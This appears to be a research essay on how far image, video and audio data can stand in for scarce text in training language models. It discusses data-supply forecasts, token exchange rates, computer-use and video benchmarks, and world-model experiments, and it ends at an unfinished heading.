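*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* makes the most direct comparison, using 50 billion tokens of one kind of data and adding as many as 200 billion of another. Adding text to visual data improved image generation and scores on every group of visual questions. Adding captioned images to text made the model slightly worse at text, probably because of the captions' wording. Adding image-generation data made no clear difference to text.

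Another way to compare them is by how much data of one kind can replace data of the other. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, a token of ordinary text improved accuracy more than an extra token of visual questions did. In Wu and colleagues' scaling study, which measured loss on text, a multimodal token replaced only about half a text token, and most of that value probably came from the captions. Because the studies used different measures, the ratio between their results means little, but text clearly replaced visual data better than multimodal data replaced text.

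The tests explain part of the asymmetry. Visual questions are asked and answered in words, so better language skills help even if the model learns nothing new about how things look. Text benchmarks contain no pictures, so better vision can't raise scores as directly. A fairer test of whether text improves vision would avoid words. The best one available is image generation without a prompt, where training on repeated letters helped more than training on real text.

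Strong language skills can also make a model attend less to images. The Meta and Oxford researchers trained models on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models that had started with more text gave less of their attention to the image, which suggests that they relied more on what usually goes with the surrounding words.

However, developers can train a model on text alone first and add images later with little loss in performance, at least at the scale tested. In one of the larger runs, the researchers introduced images only after 60% of training but kept the total amount of image data the same. The model scored 40.7% on visual questions, compared with 41.4% for one trained on images from the start.

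## How much training data images, audio and video supply

A developer running out of text might want images and video because they are so plentiful, even if photographs teach a language model little that helps with text. Whether this is a good reason depends on how close developers are to running out of text and how much text a given amount of video can replace.

### How much text is left

The standard estimate of the supply of public human-written text comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI training. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to use the whole supply between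 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued.

The date when the text runs out depends partly on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. If they followed the Chinchilla study's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, the text would last until about 2028. Companies often train a smaller model on more data because smaller models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025.

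An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models can be trained on the same text more than once without much harm. Similar findings could move the date again.

The training datasets publicly reported for 2026 are well short of the limit. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the central estimate. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists text as the larger model's only input, so those tokens were probably all text. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 a year earlier.

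According to Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, language models' training datasets have grown 2.7-fold per year. At that rate, a developer who used 32 trillion tokens in April 2026 would reach 300 trillion in mid-2028. But published dataset sizes have recently grown more slowly. The largest were about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and at 2.7-fold per year they would have reached about 110 trillion by 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their figures, so some developers may be much closer to the 300-trillion-token limit.

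Tong and colleagues nevertheless say that high-quality text is nearly exhausted. Both views can be right, depending on how selective a developer is. FineWeb's developers discarded about 85% of the web text they started with to make their public training dataset. Discarding the same share of the roughly 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would leave 75 trillion, and DeepSeek's 32 trillion would be over 40% of that.

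### Epoch AI's forecast for images and video

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much training data other modalities could add. The estimate has four steps.

1. YouTube holds about 14 billion videos with an average length of 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. Epoch AI rounds this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet.
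2. People take about a trillion photographs a year, so there may be about 10 trillion images.
3. Each image or second of video counts as 22 text tokens. This comes from an encoder that describes a small picture with 32 tokens from a codebook of $2^{11}$ entries. Each of these tokens carries at most 11 bits, compared with 16 bits for a token from a text vocabulary of $2^{16}$ entries, and $32 \times 11/16 = 22$.
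4. Multiplying 20 trillion by 22 gives 440 trillion tokens, compared with 500 trillion for text.

On these figures, images and video would nearly double the supply. The study's summary says multimodal data could plausibly triple it, and the main text says this would allow training runs ten times larger. The two claims are consistent because a developer with three times the data would also train a model three times as large, which takes nine times the compute. The central figures imply only 1.9 times the data and 3.5 times the compute.

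Much of the world's photography is probably unavailable for training, because most photographs stay on people's phones or in private messages. LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections of captioned images, has fewer than 6 billion images.

The third step matters even more. Epoch AI calls its range of 2 to 290 tokens "an extremely rough guess". The table shows the effect of changing only this number. The last row uses the figure for Meta's Chameleon model, which is outside Epoch AI's range.

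| Text tokens per image or second of video | Total (trillions) | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.08 times |
| 22 | 440 | 0.9 times |
| 290 | 5,800 | 12 times |
| 1,024 | 20,480 | 41 times |

So the same pictures could add almost nothing to the supply of text or could far exceed it. Because of this uncertainty, the 80% interval in Epoch AI's final forecast runs from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens by 2030, all modalities included. For the top of that range, Epoch AI assumes 2,000 trillion text tokens and 4,000 trillion visual ones, doubles the total for growth by 2030, discards 80% as low quality and reuses the rest ten times.

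Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimates that there are 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of public recordings, mostly podcasts, that don't duplicate the sound in videos. At just under 100 tokens per second, this comes to 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Transcripts of the same recordings, at about three tokens per second of speech, would come to only 1.5 to 3 trillion.

In its 2025 report, Epoch AI raised its estimate, saying that multimodal data might increase the supply tenfold or more. With the 2024 counts of images and video, that increase would require about 225 tokens per image or second of video. Epoch AI based the new figure on existing ways of turning pictures into tokens, but acknowledged that nobody knows how to equate them with text. It added that the extra data will help developers keep scaling only if training on it improves valuable abilities by a comparable amount. There was little research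 on this in 2024, and experiments since then give little reason to think that visual tokens can replace text on a nearly equal basis. Epoch AI's list of its scaling research, *AI scaling*, shows no newer estimate of the supply for April to November 2026.

### An hour of video

A one-hour video of a lecture, sampled at one frame per second, has 3,600 frames. At 256 tokens per frame, that comes to 921,600 tokens. If the lecturer speaks 160 words per minute, the transcript has 9,600 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. The frames therefore supply about 77 times as many tokens as the transcript.

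But if the lecturer shows 40 slides and otherwise stands still, one frame per slide would preserve nearly all the useful visual information, because the other frames are almost all repeats. Those 40 frames come to 10,240 tokens, fewer than the transcript. A basketball match, however, needs more than one frame per second.

Engineers choose the frame rate, the resolution and the size of the patches, and the token count follows from those choices.

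| How the software processes the hour | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 12,000 |
| 1 frame per second, 22 tokens each | 79,200 |
| 1 frame per second, 224 × 224 pixels, 28-pixel patches | 230,400 |
| 1 frame per second, 224 × 224 pixels, 14-pixel patches | 921,600 |
| 1 frame per second, 448 × 448 pixels, 14-pixel patches | 3,686,400 |
| 24 frames per second, 224 × 224 pixels, 14-pixel patches | 22,118,400 |

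Some of these choices change what the model can learn. A higher resolution may let it read the small print on a slide, and video at 24 frames per second shows how a ball bounces. But as resolution and frame rate increase, the number of tokens grows much faster than the information. LeCun's comparison has the same problem because it counts bytes, which also grow faster than the information.

### Emu3.5: 790 years of footage

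The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has published unusually full details of a large training run built around video. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a 34-billion-parameter model trained to predict both text and image tokens, using about 63 million internet videos averaging 6.5 minutes each.

Software divided each video into scenes, then took the middle frame of a short scene and several evenly spaced frames from a longer one, rather than sampling at a fixed rate. This averaged 0.27 frames per second, or one every 3.7 seconds. A speech recogniser transcribed the sound, and the team placed the words between the frames in chronological order. They also removed videos that mostly showed someone talking to the camera and, later in training, frames that looked too much alike.

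In the first stage of training, each frame took up to 1,024 tokens, so an hour of footage came to about 995,000 tokens. That is nearly the same as in the lecture example, but with about a quarter as many frames, each in finer detail. The table shows roughly how many tokens of each kind the model saw, assuming that the published sampling shares are shares of tokens.

| Kind of data | Tokens (trillions) |
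|---|---|
| Video frames with transcripts | 7.6 |
| Text only | 2.7 |
| Images with text | 2.6 |
| Video clips with text | 0.8 |
| Image editing | 0.1 |

Text-only data made up about a fifth of the total. At three tokens per second, all the speech in the 63 million videos would come to about 74 billion tokens, or 1% of the figure in the first row. To stop the image tokens from dominating, BAAI gave each of them half the weight of a text token in the loss. Its new image encoder needed a quarter as many tokens per picture as the one in its previous model, Emu3. With the old encoder, the same pictures would have made the dataset's token count more than three times as large.

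The videos used in the run add up to about 25 billion seconds, or 0.25% of Epoch AI's estimate for the internet, so video is in no danger of running out. But selecting frames this way discards much of what makes video different from photographs. At one frame every 3.7 seconds, a model can learn that a cook chops an onion before frying it, but hardly anything about how the knife moves.

Emu3.5 is also weak evidence that video can replace text. BAAI started from Qwen3, which had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and still added about 3 trillion tokens of text to preserve the model's language skills. The experiments test how well Emu3.5 generates and edits images, illustrates stories and instructions, and plans robot actions in words and images. They show that training on trillions of video tokens can produce a capable image generator, but they don't test whether the video improved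 the model's reasoning in text.

### What a fair exchange rate would measure

Epoch AI's figure of 22 tokens per picture measures how compactly software can store the picture, so a token that records the grain of a wooden table counts as much as one that states a step in a proof. But a developer short of text needs to know how many visual tokens teach a model as much as one text token.

Let $S(T, V)$ be the score on some test of a model trained on $T$ text tokens and $V$ visual tokens, with the size of the model fixed. Find the extra amount of text $x$ that would have raised the score by as much as the visual tokens did:

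$$S(T + x,\, 0) = S(T,\, V), \qquad \text{exchange rate} = \frac{V}{x}$$

Suppose a model trained on 100 billion text tokens and 50 billion visual tokens scores as well as one trained on 110 billion text tokens alone. The exchange rate is then 50/10, or five visual tokens per text token. If the visual tokens don't raise the score at all, no number of them can replace any text. (This rate ignores the compute that it takes to process the extra tokens.)

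The rate must depend on the skill. A model learning to recognise birds in photographs may learn more from a thousand pictures than from any amount of writing about plumage, but the same pictures would probably not improve its algebra. The rate also depends on how much text the model has already been trained on, and on the encoder. If the encoder uses half as many tokens per picture without losing useful information, the rate halves too.

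Nobody seems to have measured how many multimodal tokens replace one text token for general reasoning. The closest estimates are for predicting text, and those studies disagree about whether images help at all. Wu and colleagues' scaling rule implies that two to three multimodal tokens replace one text token, but most of that value probably came from the captions. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, images make text prediction slightly worse. The gains on mazes described in words can't be converted into a rate either, because nobody trained a matching model on the same amount of additional text.

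Adding visual tokens to text tokens gives a clear total only if we know how many visual tokens are as useful as one text token for the skill in question. If ten of Epoch AI's text-equivalent tokens were as useful as one real text token for some skill, its 440 trillion text-equivalent tokens would add the equivalent of 44 trillion text tokens to the supply, or about 9%.

### Other ways to stretch the supply of text

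The cheapest alternative is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much this is worth. If a model goes through $U$ tokens $k$ times, the effect is roughly that of

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

tokens of fresh text, where $R$ is about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, ten passes 7.8 times, and no number of passes more than 16 times. Villalobos and colleagues already include a factor of two to five for repetition in their 300 trillion, so a forecaster can't count that part of the gain again. A developer can also train ever larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off.

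Synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from, has no fixed limit but takes compute to produce. Epoch AI gives a rough calculation for a generator with $N$ parameters and a new model trained with ten times its compute. The new model would have $\sqrt{10}$ times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes about $6 \times \sqrt{10}\,N \approx 19N$ operations. Writing a token takes the generator $2N$ operations, or $20N$ if it uses ten times as much compute to reason before writing, to improve the text. Producing this better text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, roughly doubling the total. Epoch AI called this very speculative in 2024, partly because models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse.

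Volume, at least, is not an obstacle. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, which is more than the whole training set for DeepSeek's V4.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs even less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens attempting the problems, or at least tens of thousands for each human-written token. But this method can replace human text mainly in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and software.

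Video can also supply facts that text omits, but a developer who only wants more tokens can start with transcripts of the speech in videos. If someone spoke throughout the internet's 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would contain 30 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4. The real total is lower because many videos have music or no sound, and much of the speech would make poor training data. Still, a text-only model can learn directly from transcripts, and in the lecture example the transcript has just over 1% as many tokens as the pictures.

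## Tasks that need sight or physical prediction

A model with no image input cannot read the height of a bar in a chart, find a button on an unfamiliar screen or tell a robot which of two cups is nearer. Training on images removes this limit, but it mainly gives the model access to more information. A text-only model cannot read a chart of monthly sales, for example, but it may describe the trend well if an accountant pastes in the table behind the chart. Adding vision saves the accountant that step but does not make the model better at describing trends.

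Text-only models can also use some software without seeing the screen. A web page is built from code that lists its buttons and text boxes, and many programs accept typed commands. A model's score on a screen-based task therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how well it sees.

### Time horizons for software and for screens

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human professional, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve such as

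$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software and research tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour ones.

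METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, contest mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes. Computer use was improving at a similar rate but was about two years behind.

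Poor vision can explain only part of the gap. In METR's comparison, horizons were about 50 times shorter both on OSWorld, where models work from screenshots, and on WebArena, where they can read each web page's structure as text. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR notes that such errors might not account for the poor results on WebArena.

The size of the gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume that β was 0.6 there too, and it took the human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations. In its more recent page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

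The measure doesn't work for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments, so a longer film does not make the questions much harder.

### Finishing the job in OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld tests fairly simple jobs. Epoch AI's examples are adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong introduced a much harder successor.

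OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. In one task, the model has to claim travel expenses by following a PDF guide, reading amounts from receipts, checking them against a bank account and finding the employee's details in an old report. It also has to respond to an email that arrives while it is working.

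A program, sometimes with help from a language model, then checks the result against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. If $s_i$ is the share of the available credit that a model earns on task i, the two standard scores, as *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them, are

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{full completion} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

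A model that earns 100%, 90% and 50% of the credit on three tasks has a partial score of 80% but a full-completion score of 33%, because it fully completed one task of the three. The difference matters because an expense claim with one wrong amount may be useless even if it passes 26 of 27 checks.

The first two rows of the table come from XLANG Lab. The next four come from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. The last two are the developers' own results, collected by Steel.dev, which tracks published scores.

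| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, one run | 31.4 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 44.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6 |

Models have clearly improved since June 2026, but the results in the table aren't comparable enough to rank the newest ones. The two runs of Claude Opus 5 have the same listed settings but differ by 13 points in full completion, with no explanation. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, that OpenAI used only the 82 offline tasks out of 108, and that Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. Models have also become faster. In simulations of response time, OpenAI put Astra at about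 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Applying METR's formula to the two Opus 5 results, as if every task took exactly 1.6 hours, gives a horizon of roughly 40 to 75 minutes, compared with two minutes in early 2025. This estimate is crude because task length seems to predict difficulty less well here than the formula assumes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of even the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes.

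Most of the remaining failures have little to do with sight. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that models usually operate the screen competently but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive mid-task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. On tasks that need visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5's partial score was 51.2%, slightly above its overall score, while Opus 4.7's was 43.9%, about five points below its overall score.

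GPT-5.5 also spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs instead of working through the screen. A text-only model could presumably do some of the same tasks that way, but the paper doesn't show how many because every model in it received screenshots.

### Questions that models can answer without looking

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2026) tested whether video benchmarks require watching the video by giving models the questions and answer options from three popular benchmarks without the videos or subtitles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

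| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers on VideoMME were lucky guesses. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, its score without the lucky guesses would be about 44% instead of 58%. That is still high for a test of video understanding.

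Zhang and colleagues describe four ways of getting the right answer without the video:

- The wording may give it away. Asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
- General knowledge may be enough. A person climbing down a cliff is probably relying on a rope.
- The other options may be silly. Nobody in a cooking video pours oil onto the floor, so it must be going into the wok.
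- The model may imagine a typical scene and happen to be right, for instance that a cat is grooming itself.

These shortcuts lead to overstated claims about vision because a model's score can rise when only its language skills have improved. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy without the video rose from 53.3% to 58.2% on VideoMME and from 52.7% to 61.1% on VideoMMMU. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra accuracy from providing the video often stayed flat or fell as models got stronger.

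That finding doesn't prove that newer models see no better than older ones. Video can't raise a model's score on questions it already answers correctly without watching, so the measured benefit of video shrinks as the model gets better at answering blind. A fairer comparison would use only questions that neither model can answer without the video, but such questions are hard to keep in supply. VideoMME's designers removed questions that the best model of the time could answer blind, but stronger models can now answer many of the remaining ones without the video.

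All of these models had trained on images as well as text, so some of the knowledge in the cliff and wok examples could have come from pictures. The examples may still be evidence of how much text teaches about the physical world.

*BabyVision*, a benchmark from January 2026, avoids many of the shortcuts by asking about things that are hard to put into words. Its 388 questions include following one line through a tangle and finding the odd shape in a grid. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could already answer expert-level science questions but scored 49.7%, lower than six-year-olds. Later models have probably narrowed the gap.

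### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A person who reaches for a glass that is about to fall recognises the glass and predicts what will happen in the next half-second. A world model predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. Video is an obvious source of training data for world models because every clip records what happened next.

The simplest approach is to predict the pixels of the next frame, but most of those pixels are irrelevant or unpredictable. When wind blows through a tree, nobody can say where each leaf will be a second later, and a model that has to predict every pixel is penalised for each one it gets wrong. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a representation of the missing part instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learns like this:

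1. Software hides large parts of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these vectors to predict the vector for each hidden patch.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the correct vectors. Training reduces the difference.

The loss over the set M of hidden patches is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left\lVert P\big(E(x_{\text{visible}}),\, i\big) - \bar{E}(x)_i \right\rVert_1$$

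where E is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ its slowly changing copy and P the predictor. Because the encoder helps to decide what its vectors contain, it can leave out the exact positions of the leaves. It could also cheat by giving every patch the same vector, which would make the loss zero. The copy guards against this, since it is a running average of the encoder's past parameters and training never adjusts it directly. But nothing guarantees that the encoder will keep every detail that matters. A hairline crack in a cup may be as easy to drop as a leaf.

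Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a new predictor that takes actions into account. To move an object, the robot starts with a photograph of the goal. It predicts where various sequences of movements would lead, carries out the first step of the best one and repeats. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

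Another Meta study from 2025 tested an earlier version, V-JEPA, on pairs of videos. One video in each pair was physically possible and the other was impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The study used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On the IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while models that predict pixels and multimodal language models scored much closer to chance. This is some of the best evidence that what a model is trained to predict matters. The result may not extend far beyond simple scenes, though. On IntPhys 2, Meta's harder sequel, most models were again near chance, while people were nearly perfect.

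Yann LeCun, who led much of this research, bases his case against text-only training partly on how much children see. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to pursue the research. Dina reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models that understand physical surroundings as a child or an animal does. The public evidence for the approach still comes largely from Meta. It shows that a JEPA can learn some physics from video and help guide a robot arm. These experiments did not test whether that knowledge would improve answers to questions posed in words.

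### Video generators as puzzle solvers

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture of a problem and an instruction, and it generated a video of its solution, such as a dot moving through a maze. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video for 78% of them, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them and might have contributed to the solutions, but the researchers found that Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

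*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a ball rolls down several ramps and lands in one of three buckets. The original problems are line drawings. The researchers used an image editor to turn the ball into a billiard ball and the lines into wooden shelves, without changing the layout.

| Model | Line drawing (%) | Photorealistic picture (%) |
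|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| Omni Flash | 56.3 | 67.5 |

Random guessing would score about 33%. Adding depth and strange textures to the drawing made no significant difference for most models, so the improvement came from realism. Generating 20 videos and taking a majority vote raised Veo 3.1's score on the realistic pictures to 68.0%.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests with sketches can underestimate what video models can do. This is true, but the same result also shows how narrow the models' knowledge is. The ball takes the same path whether or not the ramps look like wood, so a model with a general grasp of how balls roll should do about equally well on both versions, as a person would.

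### Learning grid puzzles from fewer examples

In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, to Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. They froze both models and trained small added components on each task. The language model received each puzzle as a grid written as text, while the video model received it as a short video showing the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second.

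On ARC-AGI, where a model must infer a rule from two to five examples of coloured grids, the video model solved 16.75% of tasks in two attempts and the language model solved 8.00%. Much larger language models have since done far better, so this result is better evidence of how quickly small models learn than of what either kind can ultimately achieve.

The difference was larger in route planning. After 100 training examples, the video model drew a continuous path between two points in 87% of tests, compared with 20.5% for the language model. Acuaviva and colleagues estimate that the video model needed as little as a tenth of the data. It also learned Sudoku and the two-dimensional Game of Life from fewer examples. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because its training text included a lot about chess, and the two were about equal on patterns that evolve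 along a single line.

Acuaviva and colleagues credit the video model's training on video, but the input format could explain much of the gap. A cell is right next to the one below it in a picture, but a row of characters separates them in text, so the language model has to work out which cells are neighbours. The two models nearly tie on one-dimensional patterns, where neighbours are adjacent in both formats, which fits this explanation well. Testing a network with the same design but no video training, or a generator trained only on still images, would show how much the video contributed.

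Smaller amounts of video training have had little effect on static puzzles. *Video Finetuning Improves Reasoning Between Frames* (Yang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared two image models with versions further trained on video, using visual puzzles in which the model picks the missing panel from a set of eight. Average accuracy rose from 14.1% to 15.2% for one model and from 10.3% to 13.3% for the other. Random guessing would score 12.5%, so neither version of either model could really do the puzzles.

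### Navigation from ordinary video

In most of these experiments, the model does not act, but Tong and colleagues tested whether general training helps a model predict the results of its own movements. Their model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and predicted what the camera would show next.

They then used the model to plan a route to a place shown in a photograph. The planner tried 120 sequences of eight movements, had the model predict the final view for each, and adjusted the sequences towards those whose predicted view looked most like the photograph. The researchers measured how far the planned route strayed from the correct one.

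The baseline trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Adding another 50 billion reduced the error, but adding 50 billion tokens of uncaptioned general video instead reduced it more. Captioned images and plain text also helped more than extra navigation data did. In a second experiment with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% hardly reduced the error.

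One reason may be that the navigation data was repetitive. At 256 tokens per frame, 50 billion tokens is nearly 200 million frames. Public recordings of robots driving around total tens or perhaps hundreds of hours, so the baseline must have seen the same frames many times, and more passes probably taught it little. The experiment shows that ordinary video is better than further repetition, but not that it is better than fresh navigation data.

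The 1% result is more informative because a model seems to learn mostly from general data how a scene changes as the viewpoint moves, and then to need only a little robot data to connect those changes to commands, just as one captioned photograph can establish which side is "left". Navigation is one of the easier kinds of physical prediction, since the surroundings mostly stay still while the camera moves. Predicting what happens when a gripper squeezes a sponge would be a harder test.

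### Why models with vision still miss things

Low resolution is the simplest explanation for some of the remaining failures. Many encoders shrink an image before processing it. If a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is reduced to 224 by 224, a letter 16 pixels tall shrinks to about three, which is too small to read. Keeping the full resolution with patches of 28 by 28 pixels takes about 2,600 tokens per screenshot, which adds up over a task with hundreds of steps. Developers of the leading models now use that many tokens, and Anthropic and Google ran OSWorld 2.0 at the full 1,080-pixel height, so resolution probably explains less than it used to. Timing can also cause failures. An agent that takes a screenshot, thinks and then clicks may miss a pop-up that has moved in the meantime, which a few OSWorld 2.0 tasks test.

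Vision-language models sometimes fail to use information that their image encoders have, which resolution cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which these models did worse than their own image encoders at recognising objects and judging depth. The training objective is a likely cause. A model trained to predict words can often do so from the other words, as the blind tests show, and training then does little to improve its use of the image. *BabyVision* offers a related explanation, that models lose detail when they put a picture into words before reasoning about it.

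If the objective is at fault, training on questions that can't be answered without visual input should help. Zhang and colleagues removed the 31% of a training set that GPT-5-mini could answer without the video, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. With 16 frames per video, its accuracy on questions that need the video rose from 42.9% to 45.2%. It beat a model trained on the full set by up to 6.2 points, so the removed questions were doing some harm. But a 2.3-point gain leaves most of the problem unsolved.

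The usual explanation for robots' limits is a shortage of data that records actions and their results. The navigation experiment and V-JEPA 2 both suggest that fairly little of this data is enough for steering a camera or moving a cup, once a model has learned from general video. That does not extend to handling objects in general, and web data has so far helped robots understand instructions more than it has helped them move. A video of someone kneading dough shows how the surface changes but not how hard the hands are pressing, and more such video would not add that information.

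## What this means for forecasts of AI capabilities

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend. If a milestone needs k times the compute of today's best training run, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the milestone is

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years away. At fivefold growth, a milestone that needs 100 times the compute is 2.9 years away. Anyone who believes in one of the four limits has to change something in this calculation, and each limit changes a different part of it.

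### Where each limit enters the calculation

A shortage of text caps D, the number of training tokens, in the loss formula $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. The developer can still lower the loss by increasing N, the size of the model. With the constants from the Chinchilla study, the data term is 0.068 at 32 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Doubling the supply from 300 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.006. These figures suggest that progress would slow rather than stop, though they extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs behind it, and small differences in loss can hide useful abilities.

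Missing facts would make the slope gentler, or the floor higher, on tasks that depend on those facts. A gentler slope is much worse than a fixed percentage increase in the compute required. Needing 10% more compute delays every milestone by the same three weeks. But if text-only models gained 13 points a year on some index while multimodal models gained 14, the gap after five years would be 5 points, or about four months of progress, and it would keep growing.

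If imitation caps skill, model performance levels off near that of human experts, at least in subjects where developers have only human text and human ratings to train on. A forecaster then needs to know which tasks have checkable answers, and this matters much more than whether the model was trained on images.

A model without perception cannot do some tasks at all. Suppose a random 5% of the steps in office work need sight. A text-only model could do 95% of the steps but only about 60% of ten-step jobs, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. This limit can be severe, but a developer can remove it by attaching an image encoder.

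### GPT-4 with and without its eyes

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, lists exam scores for the model with image input and without it.

| Exam | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| SAT maths (out of 800) | 700 | 690 |
| LSAT (out of 180) | 163 | 161 |
| GRE quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
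| AMC 12 maths contest (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |
| AMC 10 maths contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |

Where a question had a picture, the version without images received only a meaningless file name. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much seeing the pictures helped, and on these exams it helped little. The small differences are also hard to interpret. A correct answer on the AMC contests earns six points, so the gap is about two questions on one contest and one question in the opposite direction on the other. The GRE verbal section has no pictures, yet the version with images scored four points higher on it, which suggests that chance or some other difference between the two versions explains part of the other gaps too.

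### Open-weight models of 2026

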